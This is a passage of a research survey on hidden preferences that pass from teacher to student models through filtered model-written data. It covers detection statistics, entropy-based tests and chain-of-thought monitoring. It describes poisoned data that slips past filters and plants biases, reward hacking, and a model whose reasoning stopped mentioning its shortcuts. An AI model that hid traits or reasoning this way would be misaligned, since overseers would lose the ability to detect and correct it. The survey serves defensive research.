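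The pairs chosen by logit-linear selection worked across architectures. Ordinary answers contain meaning that different models represent in similar ways, whereas a link between owls and 087 may exist in only one model. A theory of how people choose among wordings is more likely to predict traces that depend on shared meaning. For traces specific to one model, the theory might identify where the model has a choice, but which option the preference favours would depend on that model's geometry.

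The trace can go undetected even with access to the original model. Hadley and Gultepe gave the original model lists from teachers steered toward an animal, compared its activations with those for ordinary lists, and found no sign of the animal. The gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model, did point toward the right animal, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. For lists from instructed teachers, neither measurement was useful.

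Measurements of a trained student are more informative. Amjith and colleagues trained vision-language models on number lists from teachers that preferred particular animals, then used these students to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the student's preferred animal more often than it did when the original model interpreted the prompts. Their method of reading traits from the weights also identified preferences that never appeared in the images.

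## Statistical tests on collections of text

Someone who downloads a set of model-written answers usually has neither the model that wrote them nor the instructions it followed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested whether such a person could find or remove a hidden preference. Even filters given a full description of the preference mostly failed. Later studies have had more success testing the whole collection instead of judging one answer at a time.

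### Phantom transfer

The teacher model was Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It answered the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, under a system prompt to write positively about one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The user prompt asked for short answers. Two filters then removed anything related to the target. The first used about 100 search patterns per target, and the second used GPT-5.1-mini, which was given the target and the method. It rated every answer three times and discarded it if any rating was above zero. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. For example, the pro-British teacher wrote "A software intermediary" when asked what an API is.

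Students trained on these answers then replied to 50 variants of "Name your favourite …". Students of a clean teacher almost never named the target. The table gives the percentage of replies that named the target when students were trained on Gemma's answers, for three treatments of the data.

| Student | Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Further filtering by an informed AI judge | Every answer paraphrased |
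|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Unlike the owl preference in number lists, these preferences passed between models from different companies, though unevenly. Of three further student models trained on pro-Reagan answers from Gemma-3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, but Gemma-4-12B did so only 6% of the time.

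Draganov and colleagues tried 11 treatments of the data, including random removal, and none reliably stopped the transfer. They describe the reductions as marginal, but paraphrasing lowered the average in the table from 58% to 36%. The word counts and AI judges flagged at most 6% of the answers in any biased set, about the same share as in clean data. The same kinds of filter caught cruder attacks, including every answer that contained a planted trigger word.

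The informed judge removed, for example, an answer listing things people forget for a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrasing model changed "bin liners" to "trash bags". Theories of wording cover this kind of choice between near-synonyms, and "bin liners" hints at Britain without mentioning it. But students still acquired the preference after the judge had removed such answers.

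A classifier trained on labelled examples to assign single answers to one of five sets, one clean and four biased, was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Draganov and colleagues used it to discard individual answers, which stopped the transfer for Stalin but not for the other three targets. The classifier could do much better on a whole collection. Given 1,000 answers from one set, it would assign about 300 to the correct set and about 175 to each of the others if its errors were evenly spread, a difference far too large to be chance.

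### Comparing a collection with clean answers

*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) pools the evidence this way without needing labelled examples of the bias.

1. A small language model called Sentence-BERT converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. A clean model answers the same prompt, and they subtract the embedding of its answer. This removes most of what the prompt alone determines.
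3. They average the differences over the whole collection. Differences that vary at random largely cancel out, while a consistent lean remains.
4. They compare this average with the embeddings of 780 topics, such as countries, religions, politicians and foods, and list the 20 closest.

In symbols, with φ for the embedding, the signature of a collection is

Φ = average over prompts of [φ(answer) − φ(clean answer)]

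Some topics are close to almost every collection, so Jürß and Liò can also subtract each topic's average similarity to a group of other collections. They count a target as found if at least one of the 20 topics is related to it. The tests covered 77 collections from three teachers (Gemma, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-14B), with New York City as a fifth target. The table gives the best result for each source of clean answers. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect identification and 0 for guessing.

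| Source of the clean answers | True target found | Another target wrongly found | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean copy of the teacher | 97% | 7% | 0.83 |
| The two other models | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |

Each row shows the score of the best of eight versions of the method, chosen on the same collections used to score it. The other versions scored as low as 0.40 with a clean copy of the teacher and −0.06 without one. The 77 collections also provide less evidence than 77 independent collections would, because 53 came from Gemma and most of those were filtered or paraphrased versions of the same few sets.

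Every collection had a hidden target, so the false positives are cases where the method confused one target with another, such as Reagan with Stalin. We don't know how often it would raise a false alarm on clean data. It lists 20 topics for any collection, much as Egan and colleagues' method for finding traits in model weights always returns a direction, whether or not that direction represents a trait.

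### Different teachers, different vocabulary

Jürß and Liò also compared the signatures with 50,000 common words, using an older kind of embedding that ignores word order. The table lists some of the words closest to the signatures when the clean answers came from a copy of the same teacher.

| Teacher | United Kingdom | New York City | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "Antiques", "Vintage", "Pub" | "Groove", "Boutique", "Loft" | "contemplation", "spirituality", "intrinsic" |
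| GPT-4.1 | "telly", "bloke", "Mum" | "wanna", "kinda", "dude" | "compassion", "dignity", "morals" |
| Qwen | "Enjoy", "Celebrate", "fabulous" | "Grab", "cupcake", "Go" | "respect", "should", "must" |

These words lie close to the average difference in meaning and need not occur in the answers. Still, they suggest that GPT-4.1 expressed its liking for Britain partly through dialect, while Qwen wrote more like a travel brochure. A list of suspicious words compiled from one teacher would therefore be little use for checking another. Only some of the differences look like alternative wordings of the same message, such as "telly" for "television". Others change the message, as when "must" is added to a piece of advice.

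When the clean answers came from Gemma and GPT-4.1, the list of words closest to Qwen's pro-British signature began with "the", "that", "in" and "had". Nearly the same words came first for Qwen's other four targets. The signature mostly reflected the difference in style between Qwen and the other two models, and this difference hid the smaller effect of the preference.

### A score for one suspected bias

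In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a test for an observer who already suspects a particular bias. They first weakened the safety training of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B) with about 6,000 examples of dangerous advice on extreme sports. Each model then wrote stories and computer code under a system prompt that stated a stereotype, for example that poor people are poor because they are lazy. Filters removed every text that referred to the stereotyped group, even indirectly.

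Student models trained on the remaining texts then took a test of social bias in which the only correct answer was that there was not enough information. At the worst point in training, their bias scores had risen by an average of 20 points for stories and 8 for code.

To screen a collection, Cho and colleagues calculate almost the same preference gap as the study of trait-direction drift: how much the stereotype, used as an instruction, raises the log-probability of each text. The average gap is hard to interpret on its own, since adding any sentence to the prompt changes the probabilities. Cho and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with 20 harmless sentences of the same grammatical form. For the claim that Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous, one control is "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable." The final score is

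z = (average gap for the stereotype − mean of the 20 control averages) / (standard deviation of the control averages)

They flag a collection if z exceeds 3. The table gives the range of scores across the three models.

| Stereotype about | Biased stories | Biased code | Neutral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | 7.49 to 10.76 | 3.59 to 10.95 | −0.55 to 1.29 |
| Black people as athletic | 3.94 to 6.15 | −0.07 to 6.32 | 0.67 to 2.22 |
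| Poor people as lazy | 2.58 to 4.67 | −0.78 to 5.24 | 0.12 to 2.36 |
| Men as leaders | 1.21 to 3.37 | −0.83 to 1.70 | 1.35 to 1.74 |

The test flagged 15 of the 24 biased collections and none of the 12 neutral ones. No threshold would separate the two groups completely, because seven biased collections scored no higher than the highest neutral score, 2.36. The neutral scores average 1.2 instead of zero, perhaps because a sentence about people suits a story better than one about volcanoes or glaciers, whatever attitude it expresses. A threshold of 3 therefore gives less protection against false positives than it would if neutral scores averaged zero.

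The test also needs the right model to calculate the probabilities. Each model in the table scored its own texts. When a model from another family scored the texts, neutral collections reached 6.15, well above the threshold.

A high score doesn't mean that a student will learn the bias. Mistral's code scored 7.74 for the stereotype about Muslims, but the student's bias rose by only 2.4 points. OLMo's stories scored 1.21 for men as leaders, yet the student's bias rose by 22.3 points. Draganov and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they steered a teacher's activations toward a target. The steered teacher praised the target openly, but in most cases its students named that target or a similar one in fewer than 20% of their replies.

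Transfer also depends on the kind of task. Cho and colleagues found almost no transfer through mathematics, where the largest rise was 2.5 points. In phantom transfer, a student trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open prompts. Both results support the claim that preferences show where the model has a choice, though open-ended prompts leave the content open as well as the wording. Tang and Yen's teachers passed on a tolerance of harm through correct science and mathematics solutions, so transfer can occur even when the answer is fixed.

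### A topic without an attitude

Jürß and Liò point out that a collection written against a target might have much the same signature as one written in its favour. They also trained Gemma students on answers from Qwen teachers, then asked the students for their favourite and least favourite things. The students' answers raise a similar doubt about what they had learned.

| Target | Named as favourite | Named as least favourite |
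|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 99% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 87% | 1% |
| Reagan | 98% | 43% |
| New York City | 99% | 83% |
| Stalin | 98% | 100% |

The students had acquired a preference for Catholicism and the United Kingdom, but in the Stalin case they seem only to have become more likely to produce the name, like Kim and Choi's fine-tuned teachers.

The test by Cho and colleagues could in principle identify an attitude, because the suspected sentence states one. But all the control sentences describe nature, so a high score for the sentence about Muslims could come from the mention of the group, the hostility towards it, or both. A researcher could check which by also scoring a favourable sentence about the same group.

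These collections also came entirely from biased teachers. In a mixed collection, the signature that Jürß and Liò compute would shrink in proportion to the biased teacher's share of the answers, so if one answer in ten came from that teacher, the signature would be a tenth as large. Their method also requires the original prompts, which a laboratory auditing its own training data would have but a reader of published text often would not.

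### Information density as a sign of authorship

*GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) uses the theory of uniform information density to identify the author of a text, though not the author's preferences. It calculates the surprisal of every token with a version of GPT-2, then summarises each text in 44 numbers, including the average surprisal, its variance, its jumps between neighbouring tokens, and its values in the most and least even stretches of 20 tokens. A simple classifier using these numbers separated human news articles from those of 19 text generators with an average F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Without the numbers from the two stretches, the score fell to 0.65.

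Human writing was less even than machine writing, which seems to contradict the theory. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's probabilities may be a poor substitute for human expectations, so a text that measures as uneven with GPT-2 could still be even for a human reader.

Newer detectors measure in more detail how surprisal changes through a text. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, use nine measures, including whether sudden changes occur in clusters. Their detector was 90% accurate on texts from one known model, but only about 76% accurate on texts from a model absent from its training data and on paraphrased text. The method in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) sorts tokens into levels of surprisal and compares the transitions between levels with those in reference texts. *DWT-Fusion*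 (2026) treats the sequence of log-probabilities as a signal and analyses it with wavelets, which detect local patterns at several scales.

None of these studies tests for a hidden preference, and their measures seem poorly suited to finding one. Venkatraman and colleagues found that models with the same architecture had similar profiles, so two copies of one model that differ only in a preference would probably be even harder to tell apart. If "spread" and "travel" are equally surprising in a sentence, for example, swapping one for the other leaves the profile almost unchanged.

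### Weighting positions by entropy

Watermark detectors have given extra weight to high-entropy positions for several years, but none of the tests for hidden preferences described here does so. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes ignoring tokens whose entropy is below a threshold, and *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) makes a token's influence proportional to its entropy. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a weight between 0.1 and 1 according to where its entropy falls within the passage's range.

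The gain can be large. In one test, the probability of unwatermarked text scoring as high as a typical watermarked text fell from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 160 million, or to 1 in 1.6 million when a much smaller model estimated the entropy.

A similar test for a preference would need a reference model and a guess s(v) at how well each token v fits the preference. At each position t, the reference model gives the expected fit μ_t and its variance σ_t². The observer then compares the token x_t that was written with that expectation:

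Z = Σ w_t (s(x_t) − μ_t) / √(Σ w_t² σ_t²)

Suppose the observer suspects that the model favors Britain, and the reference model gives "bin liners" 20% and "trash bags" 80%. If British wording scores 1 and other wording scores 0, the expected fit is 0.2. Writing "bin liners" adds 0.8 to the sum before weighting, and writing "trash bags" subtracts 0.2.

If the reference model is accurate and the preference is equally strong everywhere, equal weights w_t are best, because forced positions already contribute almost nothing. Entropy weights become useful when the reference model is wrong about rare words. For example, a text might have 10,000 even choices and 10,000 nearly forced ones, with one option at each that fits the preference. At the forced positions, the reference model assigns that option a probability of 0.1%, but a clean copy of the writer would choose it 1% of the time. The clean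 copy then produces 90 more fitting words than expected, which raises Z by about 1.8 and causes a false alarm more than half the time at a threshold of 1.645. Weighting by entropy reduces this increase in Z to about 0.02 and discards almost no evidence, though it doesn't correct errors at the even choices.

In *When Less is More*, Han, Xu and Cai (2026) found that a detector of machine-written text sometimes worked best with only 40% of the tokens. Dropping low-entropy tokens helped with texts from weak models, whose entropy was poorly calibrated, but not with texts from strong ones.

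## Studies of high-entropy positions in reasoning

Most research on high-entropy positions aims to make models better at mathematics. These studies measure what a model is uncertain about at such positions and how much depends on the token it picks, though they don't look for hidden preferences.

### Forking tokens

Wang and colleagues call the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens." To test whether these tokens matter more than others, they changed the temperature separately for forking tokens and for the rest. Lowering it at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at forking tokens did far less damage than raising it at other tokens, which could make the model write nonsense.

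They then trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training makes the tokens in correct solutions more probable and those in incorrect solutions less probable. One copy of each model learned from all tokens, and another learned only from the 20% with the highest entropy. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

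| Starting model | All tokens | Forking tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, training only on forking tokens also beat training on all tokens, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing.

Later studies disagree about how special these tokens are. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, reproduced the result for mathematics, and training on randomly chosen tokens did much worse. But Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, found that training on a random fifth of tokens was almost as good as training on all of them (42.6% accuracy compared with 43.6%). In a separate comparison on four benchmarks, all tokens and high-entropy tokens both averaged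 34.4%, and a random fifth averaged 33.7%. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the high-entropy tokens did worst, at 1.8%, compared with 5.8% for all tokens and 8.1% for the random fifth. If a random fifth can do nearly as well as the whole text, the success of training on forking tokens is weaker evidence that they matter than the poor results from training on the low-entropy 80%.

Wang and colleagues also found that, after reinforcement learning, 87% of the positions in the trained model's top fifth by entropy were also in the original model's top fifth. An observer could therefore use the original model's entropy to locate in advance most of the positions where the trained model's next token is most uncertain, at least after training of this kind.

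The pattern does not hold when a model reasons about images. Jin and colleagues found that training on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens gave an average score of 56.5, slightly below the 57.1 from training on all tokens. They also added noise to the images to see which tokens depended on them most. Of those tokens, 41% fell outside the high-entropy fifth, probably because a clear image often determines the next word and so lowers the entropy. A strong preference might also lower entropy. A model firmly disposed to avoid harm could have low entropy at the word that expresses its decision, and only the reference model's entropy would show that the choice had been open.

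### Sparse selection at decision points

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose better among continuations that were already likely, which they call "sparse policy selection". They had models solve mathematics problems before this training and recorded which token the trained version of each model would have preferred at each position. In four pairs of original and trained models, the top token differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The original model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high at these positions as at those where the two models agreed. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was typically the original's second choice and almost always among its top five.

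Akgül and colleagues then replaced the original model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, and the original model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. The setup nearly guarantees this result because both models always wrote their most probable token, so replacing every differing token reproduces the trained model's solution.

In a second, more informative test, they inserted the trained model's token only where the original's entropy exceeded a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed there. This affected 1% to 8% of tokens. The resulting accuracy matched the trained model's in one pair, came close in another, and improved greatly in the other two. Most of the disagreements that affected accuracy must therefore have been at high-entropy positions, but the trained model still had to supply the right token. Entropy could similarly narrow the search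 for a hidden preference, but it wouldn't reveal which option the preference favours.

*Sparse but Critical* reports similar swaps between Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it, at positions where the models' probabilities clearly differed. The table shows how many tokens had to be swapped to transfer or erase the improvement that training produced on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Training method | Swap | Tokens replaced per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
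|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on updates | Trained model's tokens into original's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| Strict limits on updates | Original's tokens into trained model's text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Looser limits | Trained model's tokens into original's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| Looser limits | Original's tokens into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

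Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the benefit didn't depend on a single token. Most of the original model's tokens were plausible in context, and many looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced, but together they made the reasoning go wrong. A reader therefore can't reliably tell from a word alone whether choosing it matters.

### Resampling from every position

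Entropy measures only the uncertainty about the next token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman et al., 2024) presents a method for measuring how much each token affects the final answer.

1. The model, here GPT-3.5, writes one step-by-step solution.
2. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%.
3. They append each of these tokens to the text so far and let the model finish the solution 30 times.
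4. A second model extracts the final answer from each version, which gives a distribution of answers for each token.
5. They average these distributions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and use a statistical model to find positions where the average changes abruptly.

For example, suppose one token has a probability of 70% and leads to answer A 90% of the time, while the only alternative leads to A 10% of the time. Before the model chooses, the probability of A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. It rises to 90% if the model writes the first token and falls to 10% if it writes the other.

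In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress. The most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" in its first reasoning step. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. Other forks were less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely at the start.

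Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 27% to 43% of solutions to mathematics and knowledge questions, in 63% of solutions to a puzzle about the last letters of names, and in 7% of short stories. They found none in a simple puzzle about coin flips. But these figures cover only the path the model actually took. When they also considered the tokens it could have written, the model had an average chance of 13% to 33%, depending on the task, of finishing without picking a token that would have greatly changed the distribution of answers. For the coin flips, the chance was 20%.

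These figures are rough. Each solution took about a million tokens to analyse, so the study covers only 30 questions per task. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each continuation by its probability, which counts probability twice because sampling already produces likely continuations more often. A few very likely continuations could dominate the results and make some changes look more abrupt than they were.

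*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school mathematics where the fork is at a function word or punctuation mark. In one, Llama-3.2-3B put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday child out of the count. When the researchers weakened the model's general leaning toward common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and solved the problem. This suggests another possible reason why function words were so common among Tang and Yen's divergence tokens, since a word like "the" can begin a different reasoning step as well as a different phrasing of the same step. Resampling from those positions would distinguish the two cases, but Tang and Yen did not do this.

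### Steering before the model commits

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is easier to influence while several answers are still possible. They chose four questions for which Llama-3.2-3B was uncertain. For a given answer, they built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations in 500 solutions that reached that answer and in 500 that did not. They then added the vector starting at different positions and measured how much more often the model gave that answer.

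One question asked about the profit or loss on a book. Steering toward "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", after which it had almost no effect. In this example, the success of steering had a correlation of 0.57 with how likely the answer had been without steering, and the average correlation over all four questions was 0.64.

Part of this pattern follows from how log-odds convert to probabilities. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, while a probability of 2% rises only to 5%. The result also concerns uncertainty about the final answer, which can differ from entropy at the next token. For example, the next token may be split between two synonyms when the answer is already settled, or be predictable while the answer is still open.

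In some of the models Blank and colleagues studied, a hidden preference seems to act like a steering vector. A preference that acts this way should have the most influence on decisions before the model has committed to an answer. Zur and colleagues steered toward answers, though, and did not test preferences.

They also found that the model's activations contain information about which final answers it is likely to reach. A linear predictor estimated the distribution of final answers better from Llama's own activations than from those of Gemma-2-2B reading the same text. The average error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.11 for Llama and 0.19 for Gemma. The test used only ten questions, but it suggests that an observer who has only the text misses some of what determines the answer.

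### Differences in ability

*R2R* compares a small and a large reasoning model to separate differences that matter from differences in phrasing. The researchers ran the small model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on solutions generated by the large one, which has 32 billion. The small model ranked a different token first at 10.8% of positions. At each of these, the researchers inserted the small model's token, let the large model finish the sentence, and used a third model to judge whether the new sentence differed from the original in meaning, logic or conclusion.

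More than half of the differences were neutral, such as "let us" for "let's". The rest, 4.9% of all tokens, were truly divergent, and the small model's entropy at these positions averaged 3.8 times its level elsewhere. Both kinds of difference were about three times as common in general questions as in mathematics, perhaps because prose allows more freedom.

These findings don't necessarily apply to preferences. A small model's entropy is often high where it is likely to make a mistake, and reinforcement learning on mathematics changes a model where its choice affects correctness. Two models that differ mainly in a preference, as Tang and Yen's two teachers seem to, may have the same factual knowledge and perform equally well on the same steps.

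*R2R* also sets aside neutral differences as noise, because they don't affect the quality of the solution and a small model can safely make those choices. But a choice between "spread" and "travel" would be neutral in this sense, and some of Tang and Yen's clearest divergence tokens seem to be too. A search for hidden preferences that kept only the positions that change the reasoning could therefore discard much of the trace.

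### Three kinds of high-entropy position

A model's probability can be split among several phrasings, several steps that affect the answer, or several actions whose consequences people care about. The table gives an invented example of each, with the same four probabilities in all three cases.

| Text so far | Possible next tokens | Token entropy | Probability after grouping by meaning | Entropy between groups |
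|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The heat will" | "spread" 40%, "travel" 30%, "move" 20%, "pass" 10% | 1.28 nats | One meaning: 100% | 0 nats |
| "The area in square metres is" | "2" 40%, "4" 30%, "two" 20%, "four" 10% | 1.28 nats | Two: 60%; four: 40% | 0.67 nats |
| "With a 2% risk of injury, the crew should" | "wait" 40%, "proceed" 30%, "pause" 20%, "continue" 10% | 1.28 nats | Stop: 60%; go ahead: 40% | 0.67 nats |

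Token entropy can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the probabilities, not on what the tokens mean. Grouping tokens with the same meaning splits the entropy into two parts:

token entropy = entropy between groups + average entropy within groups

At the first position, all 1.28 nats of entropy are within one group, so only the wording is uncertain. At the other two, 0.67 nats are between groups and 0.61 are within them, so both the message and its wording are uncertain.

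Grouping doesn't distinguish the second position from the third. Telling them apart requires looking at what the groups lead to. The area of the plate has a correct value that could be measured, whereas the decision to wait or proceed depends on how much a possible injury matters compared with finishing the work. A preference about risk should mainly affect the third position, but it could also leave a trace at the first.

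Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, use resampling to group tokens by their effect on the final answer. They trained models to judge whether two figures in financial documents refer to the same fact, and found that a position could have high entropy merely because the model's probability was split between "company" and "company's". Their method takes the five highest-entropy positions in each response, tries three alternative tokens at each position, and samples ten continuations from each alternative. A position counts as a fork only if at least one alternative changes the final answer in more than half of its continuations.

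The forks they found also depended on how they had trained the model. After training on human explanations followed by reinforcement learning, the forks included words specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". After reinforcement learning alone, more of the forks were connectives such as "but" and "because". A list of forks from one model may therefore not fit another model, even on the same task.

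This test would separate the first position in the table from the second, but it could miss the third if the decision to wait left the final answer unchanged. For an AI agent, it makes more sense to group continuations by what the agent does. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) does this for agents that analyse data, treating two descriptions of a decision as the same option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. Without this step, nearly every description was unique, so differences in wording would have looked like different decisions.

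### Cheaper ways to find decisions

Resampling takes a lot of compute, and several studies use simpler rules to find the positions that matter. *TreeAdv* (2026) describes a training method that branches at high-entropy positions but excludes formatting tokens such as spaces and brackets, because branching there rarely leads to a meaningful alternative. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly line breaks and mathematical terms such as "sqrt". Words that change the course of an argument, such as "But" and "Wait", were more common among the 1% with the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues found "wait" among the words with the highest entropy, but they averaged entropy over all occurrences of each frequent word, which may explain the difference.

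Paragraph breaks are harder to classify, because a break is layout but the next paragraph may begin a new step. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports that entropy was consistently high right after paragraph breaks in four models' incorrect solutions. The breaks made up 2% to 3% of positions, and 18% to 35% of the most uncertain positions were within two tokens of one. Since about 10% to 15% of all positions would be that close to a break, the concentration is weaker than it first appears.

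High-entropy tokens can also cluster in one short stretch of text. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that the entropy of whole sentences identified more useful places to branch than the entropy of single tokens, even when the high-entropy tokens were spaced further apart. For agents, even the average entropy of a whole step is an imperfect guide to where the forks are. In *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026), 79% of the steps that the researchers identified as forks had above-average entropy for that run.

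Comparing the grouped continuations of the model and its reference model could show whether a preference influenced a decision, which none of these rules does. A shift between groups would mean that the preference changes what the model tends to conclude or do, while a shift within a group would affect only the wording. Ten continuations per option would be far too few to detect a weak preference. Detecting a rise in the probability of stopping from 60% to 65%, at the error rates used earlier, would take about 1,000 continuations. If the next token settles which group the text belongs to, a researcher can instead read the probabilities directly from both models.

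## Could a monitor of agents and reasoning use these traces?

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the reasoning that an AI agent writes before it acts and flags signs of misbehaviour. It can catch only what a reader could notice in that reasoning. A monitor of token probabilities might also detect a preference that the agent never mentions, if the preference shifts its choice of words or actions. No known study has built such a monitor, but studies of its parts suggest where it could help and where simpler methods would work better.

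### The procedure

A company could check in five steps whether an agent has become more tolerant of injury than the model it started from.

1. It records the agent's text and the probabilities that the agent gave to the possible next tokens.
2. It runs a reference model on the same text and selects the positions where that model's entropy is high, because a firm preference can lower the agent's own entropy.
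3. At each selected position, it groups the plausible continuations by meaning, or by the action they lead to.
4. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to each group, and to the wordings within a group.
5. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios over many episodes (complete tasks) and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It sets the threshold using agents known not to have the preference.

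In the earlier example of a crew facing a 2% risk of injury, suppose the reference model stops 60% of the time and goes ahead 40% of the time, while the agent does each half the time. The total rises by log(0.50/0.40), or 0.22, each time the agent goes ahead and falls by log(0.60/0.50), or 0.18, each time it stops. The average gain is 0.02 nats per decision, so a test with 5% errors of each kind needs about 265 decisions.

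| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Record probabilities | The agent's logits (with the text alone, only a weaker test is possible) |
| Select open positions | The reference model's logits |
| Group by meaning | The ability to continue the text from any position, and a model to sort the continuations |
| Compare | A reference model with the same tokens that differs from the agent only in the preference |
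| Add up | Records of many episodes, and clean agents for setting the threshold |

A company that trains its own agents could have all of this except a well-matched reference model. Its customers often have only the text.

The 265 decisions matter mainly to someone who has only the text. A company with both models' logits can see the difference between 50% and 40% at a single position. But separately trained models differ at many positions for various reasons, so the company still has to work out which differences come from a preference.

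### How much plain reading catches

A test of wording is worth running only if it detects something that reading the text misses. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and detected reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) in programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could work far better than looking only at actions and outputs.

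OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extends this to 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some evaluations add a hint to a question and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as cheating.

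The evaluations use a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as sensitivity times specificity. A monitor that flags 80% of the cases it should and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags each case with 50% probability scores 0.25 on average.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could come close to a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though this took more computing. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably make the reasoning harder to monitor, but OpenAI doesn't rule out that much larger runs would.

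Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", helped the monitor further. The gain was larger when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when it saw only the answer.

The main exception was Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Monitorability there was very low, and training to make reasoning more informative hasn't clearly fixed this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), such training raised the share of cases a monitor detected in programming tasks from 1.4% to 37.4%. On Scruples, a measure of how much the reasoning covered rose only from 15% to 19%, which is well within the uncertainty. A wording test might fill this gap, but the four audits that Madl tried also failed to detect a tendency to agree with users.

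*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high. But both checks could miss a hidden preference that tips a close decision, because the stated reasons would be enough to reach that decision. The paper presents the scores as a complement to tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

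*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that successful monitoring depends on how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The analysis assumes that the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the output. A hidden preference doesn't fit this assumption because it belongs to the model and may change the wording of the reasoning without changing the output.

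### Training that changes what a model writes

Training can also remove the evidence a reader relies on. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

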